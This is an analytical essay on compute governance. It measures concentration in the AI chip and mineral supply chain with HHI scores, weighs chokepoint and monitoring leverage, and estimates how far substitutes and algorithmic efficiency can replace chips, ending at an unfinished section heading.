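Cutting off supply is only one way to use a central position. Farrell and Newman distinguish the *chokepoint effect*, by which a state limits or penalises others' use of a network's hubs, from the *panopticon effect*, by which it learns from what passes through them. The two effects require different powers. In bank messaging, the United States and its allies could use both effects when they agreed. On the internet, US agencies could legally compel American companies to hand over data about foreigners, but no US institution could make those companies cut other states off.

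An input can be important because of the information it gives whoever controls it, even if losing the input would cause no shortage. Mineral criticality formulas have no term for this kind of advantage. LOGINK, a free logistics platform run by China's Ministry of Transport, has cooperation agreements with at least 24 foreign ports. Bromley and colleagues rate dependence on it as high, although China has never used it to coerce anyone. One reason for the rating is that LOGINK's records of cargo and routes could help China target its export controls more precisely and find smuggling routes.

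An overseer can deny an input effectively only if it controls nearly every source the target could turn to. To learn from an input, it needs a point where someone records the units, legal access to those records, and a known link between the units and AI computing. The table applies both tests to the six inputs, using illustrative judgements, not published ratings.

| Input | What denial would stop | What supply records would reveal |
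|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | New factories for the most advanced chips | A ceiling on advanced production, but not who gets the chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | New accelerators, once stocks run out | A rough count of accelerators |
| Advanced packaging | New accelerators, once stocks run out | A close count of processors and the firms ordering them |
| Design software | New and revised designs, but not production of existing ones | Who is designing advanced chips, but not how many they make |
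| Helium | Chipmaking in general, along with many other uses | Almost nothing about AI |
| Gallium | Some power, radio and optical components | Almost nothing about AI |

Monitoring inputs close to the finished accelerator gives the best information. Denying an input further upstream affects more of the chip industry, but less precisely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, follows the same pattern. It suggests that monitoring could start with high-bandwidth memory, processor fabrication, and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV scanners, but it does not list any raw materials.

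The records mostly belong to companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) stresses that firms have chokepoint power of their own, because they can decide who gets scarce capacity, change licence terms or turn customers away. A government without authority over those firms would have to rely on their goodwill or on help from the government that has that authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists what a full tracking system might include: equipment tracking, a global registry of compute, chain-of-custody records for chips, identity checks on buyers, and checks on where chips are after sale.

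According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments can rule out secret dangerous development only if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify what those chips are doing. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If the world had 10 million AI chips, for example, and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for such a training run. This is a strong reason to collect records at the few places new chips come from, since Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold.

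### Spreading supply or keeping it concentrated

Minerals policy and much economic-security policy treat concentration as a problem to fix. Bromley and colleagues want as many countries as possible, including neutral ones, to help reduce dependence on an adversary, because a wider effort costs less and damages markets less. Akimitsu finds that the concentration of critical minerals comes mostly from refining, not geology, so governments could reduce it by building refineries elsewhere.

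*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same argument within AI policy. It calls the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced AI chips a strategic vulnerability and recommends that countries make AI chips at home, because a Chinese invasion would cut the West off from new chips.

Barnett, by contrast, calls the concentrated chip supply chain a governance asset that governments should actively preserve. He is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. A few factories are easier to monitor than many, and a treaty is easier to enforce if a country that breaks it cannot make its own chips. At a minimum, he wants governments to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept future inspections. *An International Agreement* warns that a country might join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and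 then withdraw.

Both sides can argue that the harm they fear is hard to reverse. Barnett rates the loss of the ability to track new chip production as difficult to reverse, because factories and know-how remain in place once they have spread. A supporter of resilience can reply that a war over Taiwan would also be hard to reverse, and that its damage would reach far beyond AI.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to. Suppose TSMC made all of the most advanced chips in Taiwan and then moved half of that production to the United States. The HHI by country would fall from 10,000 to 5,000, and one earthquake or blockade could no longer stop all production. An overseer would still have only one company and two governments to deal with. Khan prefers a similar policy, which would keep advanced production within the United States and allied democracies and keep China dependent on them. The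 aims conflict when production spreads to countries outside that coalition. Bromley and colleagues welcome neutral producers, but concede that some neutral states cannot enforce export controls and might pass technology to an adversary. The two camps disagree mainly about which countries should host advanced production, and much less about how many sites there should be.

Countries outside the coalition have good reason to object to such an arrangement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects chip-importing states to resist controls that give others leverage over them, and reports complaints of "AI protectionism" and American dominance. It also warns that established AI companies could capture the regulator, that controls could suppress academic and open-source research, and that authoritarian governments could abuse them. The concentration of power that Sastry and colleagues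 warn of could also entrench existing inequalities and lead to the suppression of dissent.

Some advocates of a halt share part of this worry. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four possible futures by their risk of locking in a bad political order, such as a lasting global dictatorship. They rate the risk as high for a US national project that seeks control over AI worldwide. They rate it as medium for their preferred future, in which countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and also for a continuation of today's light regulation. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they depend on who holds control, which a concentration index would miss because the same small group of factories could serve one dominant state or a group of states that check each other.

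One response is to divide control without dispersing production. Sastry and colleagues discuss a speculative design in which AI chips would run a very large training job only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. No government could then abuse the system alone, though any party with a veto could also block useful work. For more ordinary controls, they recommend judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, and legal limits on what regulators may demand.

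A coalition also has a practical reason to accept such limits. Farrell and Newman expect that if the United States overuses its position, the most serious challenge will come from its allies, because they control important parts of the same networks and could credibly build alternatives. In the chip supply chain, those allies include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The United States needs their cooperation to exercise most of its leverage.

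## Measuring concentration in the AI supply chain

Concentration is the easiest part of a criticality assessment to apply to compute, because analysts track market shares for machines and components as well as for metals. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) can score the markets for lithography machines and for a metal on the same scale, but it is harder to determine whether the two scores mean the same thing.

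### How the index works

The HHI adds up squared percentage shares, so large suppliers count for much more than small ones. A firm with half the market contributes 2,500 points, while ten firms with 5% each contribute 250 in total.

High-bandwidth memory makes a simple example because only three firms sell it. Akimitsu gives the leader about 57% of the market and reports an index of 4,174, which matches shares of 57%, 22% and 21%:

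57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. For high-bandwidth memory, that number is 2.4. The market has three sellers, but their shares are unequal, so it is more concentrated than a market split equally among three firms.

US competition authorities use the index to judge mergers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* calls a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Five equal firms would score 2,000, and six would score 1,667. The authorities first adopted this threshold in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. The Trump administration has kept the 2023 guidelines, according to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025). A merger that raises a market's score by more than 100 points, to above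 1,800, is presumed illegal unless the companies rebut the presumption. The threshold is a useful reference point because it is familiar, but it has no special meaning for supply security or oversight.

### The AI supply chain on one scale

Akimitsu calculates an index for each layer of the AI supply chain with enough data. The mineral figures come mainly from the US Geological Survey, and most of the figures for chips and cloud computing come from market-research firms. For AI models, Akimitsu uses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers. The values are as of July 2026, and the data and code are public.

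Because the evidence is uneven, each figure has one of four confidence labels:

- **Measured:** a direct count or official statistic, such as each country's share of gallium production.
- **Derived:** a calculation from measured figures.
- **Modelled:** an estimate with stated assumptions, such as an industry body's figures for cobalt refining.
- **Proxy:** a stand-in for the quantity of interest, such as cloud companies' revenue in place of the computing capacity they own.

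Many sources group the smallest suppliers together. Akimitsu includes them in the size of the market but leaves their squared shares out of the sum, so every score is a lower bound. The omission makes little difference when one supplier dominates. TSMC has 90% of advanced packaging, and the published score of 8,100 is 90 squared. Even if a single rival held the other 10%, the score would rise by only 100.

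The convention matters more for cloud computing, where the top three firms have 63% of the market. Three firms with that combined share must contribute at least 1,323 points, so the published score of 1,410 includes at most 87 points for all other firms. Ten equal firms sharing the remaining 37% would contribute 137 points, though the score would still be well below 1,800.

The table shows Akimitsu's main results. The last column divides 10,000 by each score.

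| Market | Whose shares count | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Firms | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Firms | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Firms | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium | Countries | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV scanners | Firms | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

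Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises on the way from finished AI models to raw materials, while public debate focuses on the models. The two ends of this table do differ, but concentration does not rise steadily between them. Akimitsu puts one firm's share of the AI accelerator market at 86%, and SUERF's *Unpacking the AI supply chain* puts Nvidia's share of AI hardware at more than 90%. Accelerators have no index in Akimitsu's tables, but a share of 86% implies a score of at least 7,396, far higher than the scores for the memory and design software used to make them. Copper mining, at the raw-material end, scores only 1,206, about the same as the use of AI models.

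Some bottlenecks have causes other than concentration. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, so electricity can limit the building of data centres even where many companies generate it. Akimitsu therefore gives no index for electricity. Helium is also missing from the tables, so five of the six inputs compared earlier have a published score.

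### From the ground to the refinery

For several minerals, Akimitsu calculates separate scores for reserves, production and refining. Reserves are the deposits that companies can mine profitably at current prices.

| Mineral | Reserves | Production | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | no figure |
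| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

The score rises at every stage for which there are data. China has only 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt, and has 32% of graphite reserves but processes 93% of graphite. The refining scores for cobalt, graphite and rare earths include only China's squared share, so the true scores are probably a little higher, which would strengthen the pattern. Geology matters most for cobalt, since the Democratic Republic of Congo has half the reserves and 73% of mine production.

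Gallium has no reserve figure because it is recovered from other ores, but the same reasoning applies. China's position comes from the plants it built and kept running while Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production because Chinese metal was cheaper. Gallium and EUV scanners have almost the same score, although a rival gallium industry would take far less time to build than a rival EUV machine. The index measures only how concentrated supply is today, so it can't be used to tell how long that concentration will last.

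### Chokepoints outside the headlines

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* is an interactive database of the tools, materials and companies behind advanced logic chips. It uses data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which also published Khan's report. The Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* describes a revision that added companies' market shares and replaced most of the 2019 data with figures for 2024. The database can be used to partly check Akimitsu's scores for chips.

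Both sources name ASML as the only maker of EUV scanners. They are not independent, because Akimitsu cites earlier CSET research that the first version of the Explorer also relied on, but nobody seems to dispute the point. For design software, Khan listed four firms with shares of 37%, 25%, 15% and 13%. These shares give a concentration index of 2,388, reasonably close to Akimitsu's more recent 2,030.

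Akimitsu's scores for memory and packaging are harder to check. The Explorer covers logic chips, not memory. CSET's analysis of its 2024 data covers the machines used for advanced packaging, of which US firms sell 65%, but not the packaging service that TSMC provides. Each score therefore depends on a single market-research firm's estimate. This is a weakness for compute governance because memory and packaging are among the best places to count accelerators.

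The Explorer is more useful for finding inputs that few people discuss. Lin identifies several in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using an older version of the data. Wafer bonders, which join silicon wafers, come mostly from the Austrian company EV Group (83%) and the German company SUSS MicroTec (13%). Those shares give an index of about 7,060, far above the score for high-bandwidth memory. Two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, make 96% of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist. Sweden's Mycronic has 97% of the market for laser lithography tools, which can write patterns without a mask but are too slow for mass production.

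The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain* recommends a second look at wafer bonders, ion implanters and the scanners one step below EUV. But a high concentration index is only a reason to investigate further. Japan has 88% of the market for wafer handlers, which implies an index of at least 7,744. Lin notes, however, that these machines are relatively simple and that five other places, including China, already make them. A country cut off from Japanese wafer handlers could probably manage, even though their index is nearly twice that of high-bandwidth memory.

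### Firms, countries and plants

Akimitsu scores gallium by country, counting China as a single supplier, but scores packaging by firm, counting TSMC as one. If, for example, ten Chinese refiners had equal shares of China's 99% of world gallium production, an index calculated by firm would be only about 980, well below the merger threshold. Yet the Chinese government could still stop all ten from exporting.

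The next table shows the scores recalculated by firm and by country. Apart from Akimitsu's published scores, the figures are illustrative calculations from market shares in Akimitsu and Lin, some of which are several years old.

| Input | HHI by firm | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | about 9,200 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | about 6,600 |
| Photoresist-coating machines | at least 4,600 | about 9,200 |
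| Wafer bonders | about 7,060 | about 7,060 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| EUV scanners | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Gallium | no figure | 9,804 |

Design software rises the most when concentration is measured by country instead of by firm. It has the lowest score by firm because several companies compete, but Lin reports that US companies have 96% of the market. By country, it scores higher than wafer bonders and probably higher than packaging. High-bandwidth memory also rises, because SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean.

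AI developers are also much more concentrated by country than by organisation. Akimitsu reports an index of about 490 by organisation, based on the number of frontier models each released in 2025. The index by country is about 5,540 for 2026, but that figure covers only 23 models released by July. The full-year data for 2025 are more reliable. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models that year and American ones released 68, which implies an index of at least 4,040.

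Neither unit shows where production takes place. The Explorer assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and it has no data on the location or capacity of individual plants. The location of production can differ greatly from its ownership. According to Khan, China had 20% of the world's chip-making capacity in 2020, but foreign companies owned more than 40% of that, so Chinese companies owned less than 12% of the world total. Micron is American, but in 2021 its most advanced memory plants were in Taiwan and Japan. The US government could give orders to Micron's management, but only Taiwan and Japan could readily send inspectors to those plants.

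An overseer should therefore choose the unit according to what it plans to do. Export licensing calls for shares by country, and an agreement with suppliers to report their customers calls for shares by firm. Inspectors need a list of plants. Khan provides another useful count, the smallest group of governments that would have to cooperate to control an input:

- **EUV scanners:** the Netherlands.
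- **Machines that coat wafers for advanced lithography:** Japan.
- **Design software:** the United States.
- **The most advanced photomasks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern:** Japan, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.

This list is closer than an HHI to what a coalition needs to know, but it dates from 2021 and identifies which governments are able to impose controls, not which are willing to.

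### Where the market begins and ends

An analyst must also decide which products belong to the same market. EUV scanners alone score 10,000 because only one company in the world can make them. If the market includes all lithography tools, Dutch firms have 79% and Japanese firms 17%, according to CSET, and the score falls to about 6,530. If it includes all chipmaking equipment, the shares that Khan gives for the six largest firms produce a score of 941, which is below the merger threshold even though the market still includes EUV scanners.

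Defining the market more narrowly has the opposite problem, because nearly every product has only one maker if the definition is precise enough. A score of 10,000 is therefore easy to produce and may mean little. Gallium's score also depends on a narrow definition. It covers primary, low-purity gallium, but chipmakers need a much purer form, and the companies that purify the metal may be in a different country from those that first extract it.

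When concentration is measured for oversight, the market should include any substitute the overseen party could realistically use. Lin notes reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made 7-nanometre chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. A regulator trying to prevent such chips from being made would therefore have to count those scanners too. In Lin's data, ASML made 91% of the relevant type and the Japanese company Nikon made 9%, so the regulator would need help from Japan as well as the Netherlands.

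### Ownership, spare capacity and legal reach

Market shares can hide who owns a supplier. Lin counts Mattson Technology among the firms that give the United States 90% of the market for rapid thermal processing tools, which heat wafers very quickly. Mattson is based in the United States, but Beijing E-Town, a Chinese state-backed investor, bought it in 2016, and CSET counts it as Chinese. An American official who relied on Lin's figure would overestimate how much of the market was out of China's reach. Similarly, Arm licenses basic processor designs to many chip companies, and Lin includes its 43% of that market in the British share but describes the company as Japanese-owned. Under the Explorer's rule about parent companies, Arm would count as Japanese.

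The shares also measure sales rather than capacity. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product from which producers recover gallium, but they recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites a study that puts the potential supply from existing ore-processing streams at five times current production. The refineries would need new equipment to recover it, so this supply would not be available immediately, but it makes China's position weaker than a score of 9,804 suggests. CSET notes that its data also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. A Chinese company could therefore make progress on such tools without any change in the index.

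Market share does not measure legal reach, which is its largest omission for an overseer. American companies make no EUV scanners, so the US market share is zero. But ASML's machines contain American technology, and the US government claims the right to control some foreign products on that basis, under the *foreign direct product rule*. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a company that defied the rule could face fines, seizure of assets or loss of access to American technology. If ASML complies, the United States has something close to a veto over the EUV scanner market.

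Congress is considering using this power more forcefully through the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. If they failed to show progress, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself on foreign-made items that use US software, technology or components, according to Senator Kim's office. The bill would also cover support for machines already in China, as EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as its main targets. A House committee advanced the bill in April 2026, but it was still a proposal as of early December.

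*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, quotes Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise". The Dutch foreign minister insisted that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, and the EU's trade commissioner raised serious concerns.

How much control the United States has over ASML's exports depends on American law, the parts inside the machines and how far the Netherlands is willing to resist. Market share doesn't measure any of these factors. Using this control could also weaken it, because it gives foreign companies a reason to design American parts out of their products. Khan notes that when the United States put unilateral controls on satellites, companies in allied countries began making satellites for the customers that American firms could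 no longer serve.

### Whether concentration proves power

Economists have long warned that a concentrated market isn't proof of market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level. Akimitsu reviews several of their arguments. Carl Shapiro points out that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that a national figure may not correspond to any market in which companies compete. Steven Berry and colleagues insist on studying each industry separately, because a concentration figure can't show how an industry's firms behave. The choice of market boundary can even reverse a trend. One study found that product markets in the United States became more concentrated at the national level between 1990 and 2014, while local markets became less so.

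Akimitsu replies that the boundary problem is already settled for the main AI inputs. Each market is a single production step, such as EUV lithography or gallium refining, that users cannot easily replace, so a high score reflects a real bottleneck. This is a good answer for EUV scanners. It is less convincing for cloud computing, which Akimitsu accepts could be defined in other ways. A narrow production step can also score high without being much of a bottleneck, as is the case for wafer handlers.

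The reply also leaves part of the warning unanswered. Akimitsu acknowledges that a supplier with a large share may be unable to raise its price if new firms can enter easily or if its customers are powerful. ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, but it sells most of them to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which may therefore have considerable bargaining power.

This matters less for oversight than for competition policy. An overseer needs ASML to be able to refuse a sale, and the refused customer to have no other supplier, whether or not ASML can raise its prices. Strong customers elsewhere may make refusal cheaper for ASML, because it can still sell to them. Easy entry is a more serious problem, because a new supplier could serve the customer that the coalition turned away. The argument therefore depends on how hard each input is to replace, which Akimitsu judges from technical descriptions and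 does not estimate for the chip inputs.

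## Measuring how easily an input can be replaced

Concentrated supply gives an overseer little leverage if the party being overseen can do without the product, as it probably can with Japanese wafer handlers. Criticality studies usually measure replaceability by asking experts to rate substitutes. Economists instead use the elasticity of substitution, which shows how much output a user would lose without the input.

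### How assessors rate substitutes

In the EU's 2011 and 2014 assessments, experts gave each material a single substitutability score that took account of what might become possible later. Blengini and colleagues replaced this with formulas, and they count only substitutes that are proven and on the market today. Assessors search the internet for the material, its use and words such as "alternatives", and turn to patent databases if that fails. They then mark each substitute's cost and performance:

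| Cost of the substitute | Similar performance | Reduced performance |
|---|---|---|
| Similar or lower | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Up to twice as high | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| More than twice as high | 0.9 | 1 |

A mark of 1 means the substitute gives no relief. Tungsten shows how the marks become an index. About 60% of it goes into hard metals for cutting tools, where titanium, silicon, zirconium and aluminium can replace it. Nobody knows how much of this use each substitute could take over, so the half-and-half rule assigns half to tungsten and an eighth to each substitute. As an illustration, suppose all four worked as well as tungsten and cost no more, giving each a mark of 0.7, and nothing could replace tungsten in its other uses. The index would then be 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) + 0.4, or 0.91, which would reduce tungsten's economic importance by 9%.

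The assumption of a 50/50 split can greatly overstate how easily an input can be replaced. Tin and zinc compounds can replace indium in flat screens, but the screens perform worse. Blengini and colleagues therefore assume that 90% of screens still use indium. Without that information, the default rule would have put the figure at 50%.

Analysts can also try to infer replaceability from trade data. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) used machine learning to find exporters of chipmaking materials that would be hard to replace. The method picked out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan, but gave too little weight to China, which the researchers took as a sign that it needs more validation. They also warn that trade data can't show whether a company keeps buying from one country because it has no choice or because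 it has never had a reason to look elsewhere.

### From a rating to an elasticity

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly users shift from one input to another when their relative price changes. For two inputs X and Y, it is:

σ = percentage change in (X ÷ Y) ÷ percentage change in (price of Y ÷ price of X)

If X becomes 10% more expensive relative to Y, and users respond by using about 20% less X per unit of Y, the elasticity is 2. Economists call inputs *substitutes* when the elasticity is above 1 and *complements* when it is below 1. At zero, users need the inputs in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines.

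To get from the elasticity to lost output, economists often use a production function in which σ is constant:

Output = [a × X^r + (1 − a) × Y^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here a is X's share of costs before the disruption, and both inputs start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes X^a × Y^(1−a). The table shows an illustrative case in which X and Y each account for half of costs and the supply of Y doesn't change.

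| Elasticity | Output after losing half of X | After losing 90% | After losing all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 0% |
| 2 | 73% | 43% | 25% |

When users lose half their supply of an input, an elasticity of substitution of 2 leaves them barely better off than an elasticity of 1. The difference grows as the cut deepens, and only users with an elasticity above 1 can produce anything without the input. An overseer therefore needs a less exact estimate of the elasticity to plan a reduction in supply than to plan a complete cutoff.

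The formula also shows when losing a cheap input can stop production. Suppose a gas accounts for 1% of a factory's costs and the factory loses 90% of its supply. Output falls by about 2% if the elasticity is 1, but by 68% if it is 0.2. Akimitsu's argument that the danger is losing an input, not paying more for it, therefore depends on a low elasticity.

The EU index can't be converted into an elasticity. Gallium's index for supply risk is 0.98, which means substitutes give almost no relief, but an elasticity of 0.98 would mean users could replace a good deal of the gallium. The index also doesn't account for how far supply falls or how long users have to adjust. Because it uses current costs, a substitute that costs three times as much gets little or no credit, even though it would be cheaper than the original if a shortage raised the original's price fivefold.

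Compute users can replace an input in four main ways: buy the same part from another supplier, make it by another process, use a different chip design, or get more out of fewer chips. Each has different costs and delays, so a single substitution score for "AI chips" would leave out most of what an overseer needs to know.

### Buying the same part from someone else

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, shows how little room there is to switch suppliers. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and building a new factory takes two to four years or longer. In early 2025 TSMC was using about 70% of its capacity for 3-nanometre chips, but since late that year it has run at or above full capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through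 2028, as well as all the capacity of a planned Arizona factory that is not yet under construction.

Memory is in equally short supply. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose by more than 600% in 2025. Manufacturers could not respond quickly because they had cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. The head of SK hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

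For a while, AI companies got around these limits by outbidding makers of phones and computers for existing capacity. They are running out of capacity to buy this way, because AI already accounts for most DRAM demand. Outbidding is also an expensive way to get high-bandwidth memory, which takes three to four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM.

Advanced packaging limited AI chip production in 2023, but TSMC has since expanded its capacity considerably, and by 2026 memory and logic wafers were the tighter constraints. The packaging shortage eased even though packaging has almost twice the concentration index of high-bandwidth memory. The extra capacity helps buyers but does not make oversight harder, because it still belongs to TSMC.

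### Using another process or another chip design

A chipmaker without EUV scanners can use older DUV scanners, as SMIC reportedly did for its 7-nanometre chips. DUV scanners cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so the chipmaker splits the pattern for a dense layer into several coarser ones and prints them in turn, with extra coating and etching steps in between.

Extra exposures take up scanner time and create more chances for error. For example, if 20 layers each needed three exposures instead of one, and each extra exposure ruined 1% of the chips, the 40 extra exposures would leave 0.99^40, or about 67%, of the chips that a single-exposure process would have produced. The factory would also need more scanners to process the same number of wafers.

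If this made chips more than twice as expensive and somewhat worse, DUV would not count as a substitute under the EU's scoring. That is reasonable for a company that has to compete on price, but a government that wants its own AI chips may pay the extra cost for years. An assessment for compute governance should therefore estimate how many usable chips the older process can produce, and give cost less weight.

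Buyers can change the chip design more easily. A cloud company unhappy with NVIDIA's prices can use Google's chips or design its own, though it then has to adapt its software. But CNAS notes that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7 both rely on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's packaging. Analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million, reportedly because of limited packaging capacity. Even if designs are close substitutes, switching between them doesn't protect a buyer from losing an input that they all need.

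Older designs have the same problem. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of H200 chips to China, NVIDIA moved the TSMC capacity it had reserved for those chips to Vera Rubin.

### China's own chips as a substitute

China's domestic production combines all three of these replacements (different suppliers, an older process and different designs) and is the most direct test of how replaceable foreign chips are. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Even the reduced 2026 forecast for Google alone is fifteen times as high. Kessler's figure covers only one company and is eighteen months old, so it is a weak guide to current output, but CNAS still described China as "severely chip-constrained" in May 2026.

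Analysts also have to adjust a count of chips for performance. If a domestic chip did half the work of an imported one, for example, it would take 200,000 domestic chips to replace 100,000 imports. The share of lost computing that domestic production replaces measures substitution better than an expert's score, because analysts can update it every year and compare it with earlier forecasts.

The number of accelerators a country can build also depends on the scarcest component. An accelerator needs processors and memory in fixed proportions, so the elasticity between them is close to zero. If a country could make processors for a million accelerators but had enough high-bandwidth memory for only 300,000, it could build 300,000. None of the three main memory makers is Chinese, so an estimate based on China's processor factories alone could greatly overstate what it can produce. CNAS recommends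 tighter controls on high-bandwidth memory to stop scarce supplies from reaching unauthorised users.

### Doing more with fewer chips

When a metal becomes scarce, manufacturers often use less of it in each product before they switch to another material, because using less usually requires less redesign. Indium's continued use in screens fits this pattern. The equivalent for compute is algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if efficiency triples, a developer needs a third as much compute to train an equally capable model.

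Researchers disagree widely about how fast it improves:

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and training methods, small models, 2019–2025 | about 1.9× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Changes to models and training, extrapolated to large runs | 2.2× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Reaching GPT-2's prediction accuracy, 2019–2026 | about 2.5× |
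| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× |
| MIRI | Catching up with a capability that already exists | 60× |

The figures of 1.9 and 2.5 are illustrative yearly rates calculated from published totals. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public datasets and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models and methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a total gain of 700-fold since GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

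Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that published estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining, the main stage of training, range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and tests of capability become too easy before they can show a long trend. Most estimates also leave out later stages of training, which have become much more important. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Barnett's institute, MIRI, finds the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute and measures how quickly that minimum falls.

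Progress in efficiency may have sped up recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Error also falls when a company uses more compute, so this doesn't measure efficiency directly.

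The yearly rate determines how long a developer would need to make up for lost chips. The next table shows an illustrative calculation that assumes a constant rate.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time to make up for losing half the compute | Time to make up for losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 40 months |
| 3× | 8 months | 25 months |
| 10× | 4 months | 12 months |
| 60× | 2 months | 7 months |

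These are the times a developer needs to regain its original level of capability. Competitors that keep their chips and use the same improvements advance at the same pace. With improvements of 10× a year, a developer with a tenth of their compute would stay a year behind. A coalition that wants to keep a rival behind can therefore benefit from chip controls for much longer than one that wants to stop anybody from reaching a particular capability.

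Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, but they also make each extra chip more useful, which may be why efficiency gains haven't reduced the demand for chips. CNAS finds that AI companies want more compute than they can get even though their models are becoming more efficient, and that renting an H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2023, costs more than it did several years ago.

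### Whether efficiency gains themselves need compute

The recovery times also assume that developers who have lost most of their chips would keep improving their algorithms at the old rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It attributes most of the measured gain to replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large training runs much more than small ones. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A developer limited to small runs would miss much of the benefit. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the 2.2× estimate comes from extending the trend to 10^23.

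Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviews past advances and reaches a similar conclusion, that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Davidson (2026) replies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect is probably small, because AI companies are likely to remeasure their progress every few months at the scale they currently use. That reply depends on a guess about company practice, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

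Data improvements may also depend on compute, though it can be another developer's. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. A developer cut off from chips could use this method only while it could still query or download stronger models. Distillation is therefore better for catching up than for taking the lead, which may help explain why MIRI's estimate is so high.

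### Whether researchers can replace compute

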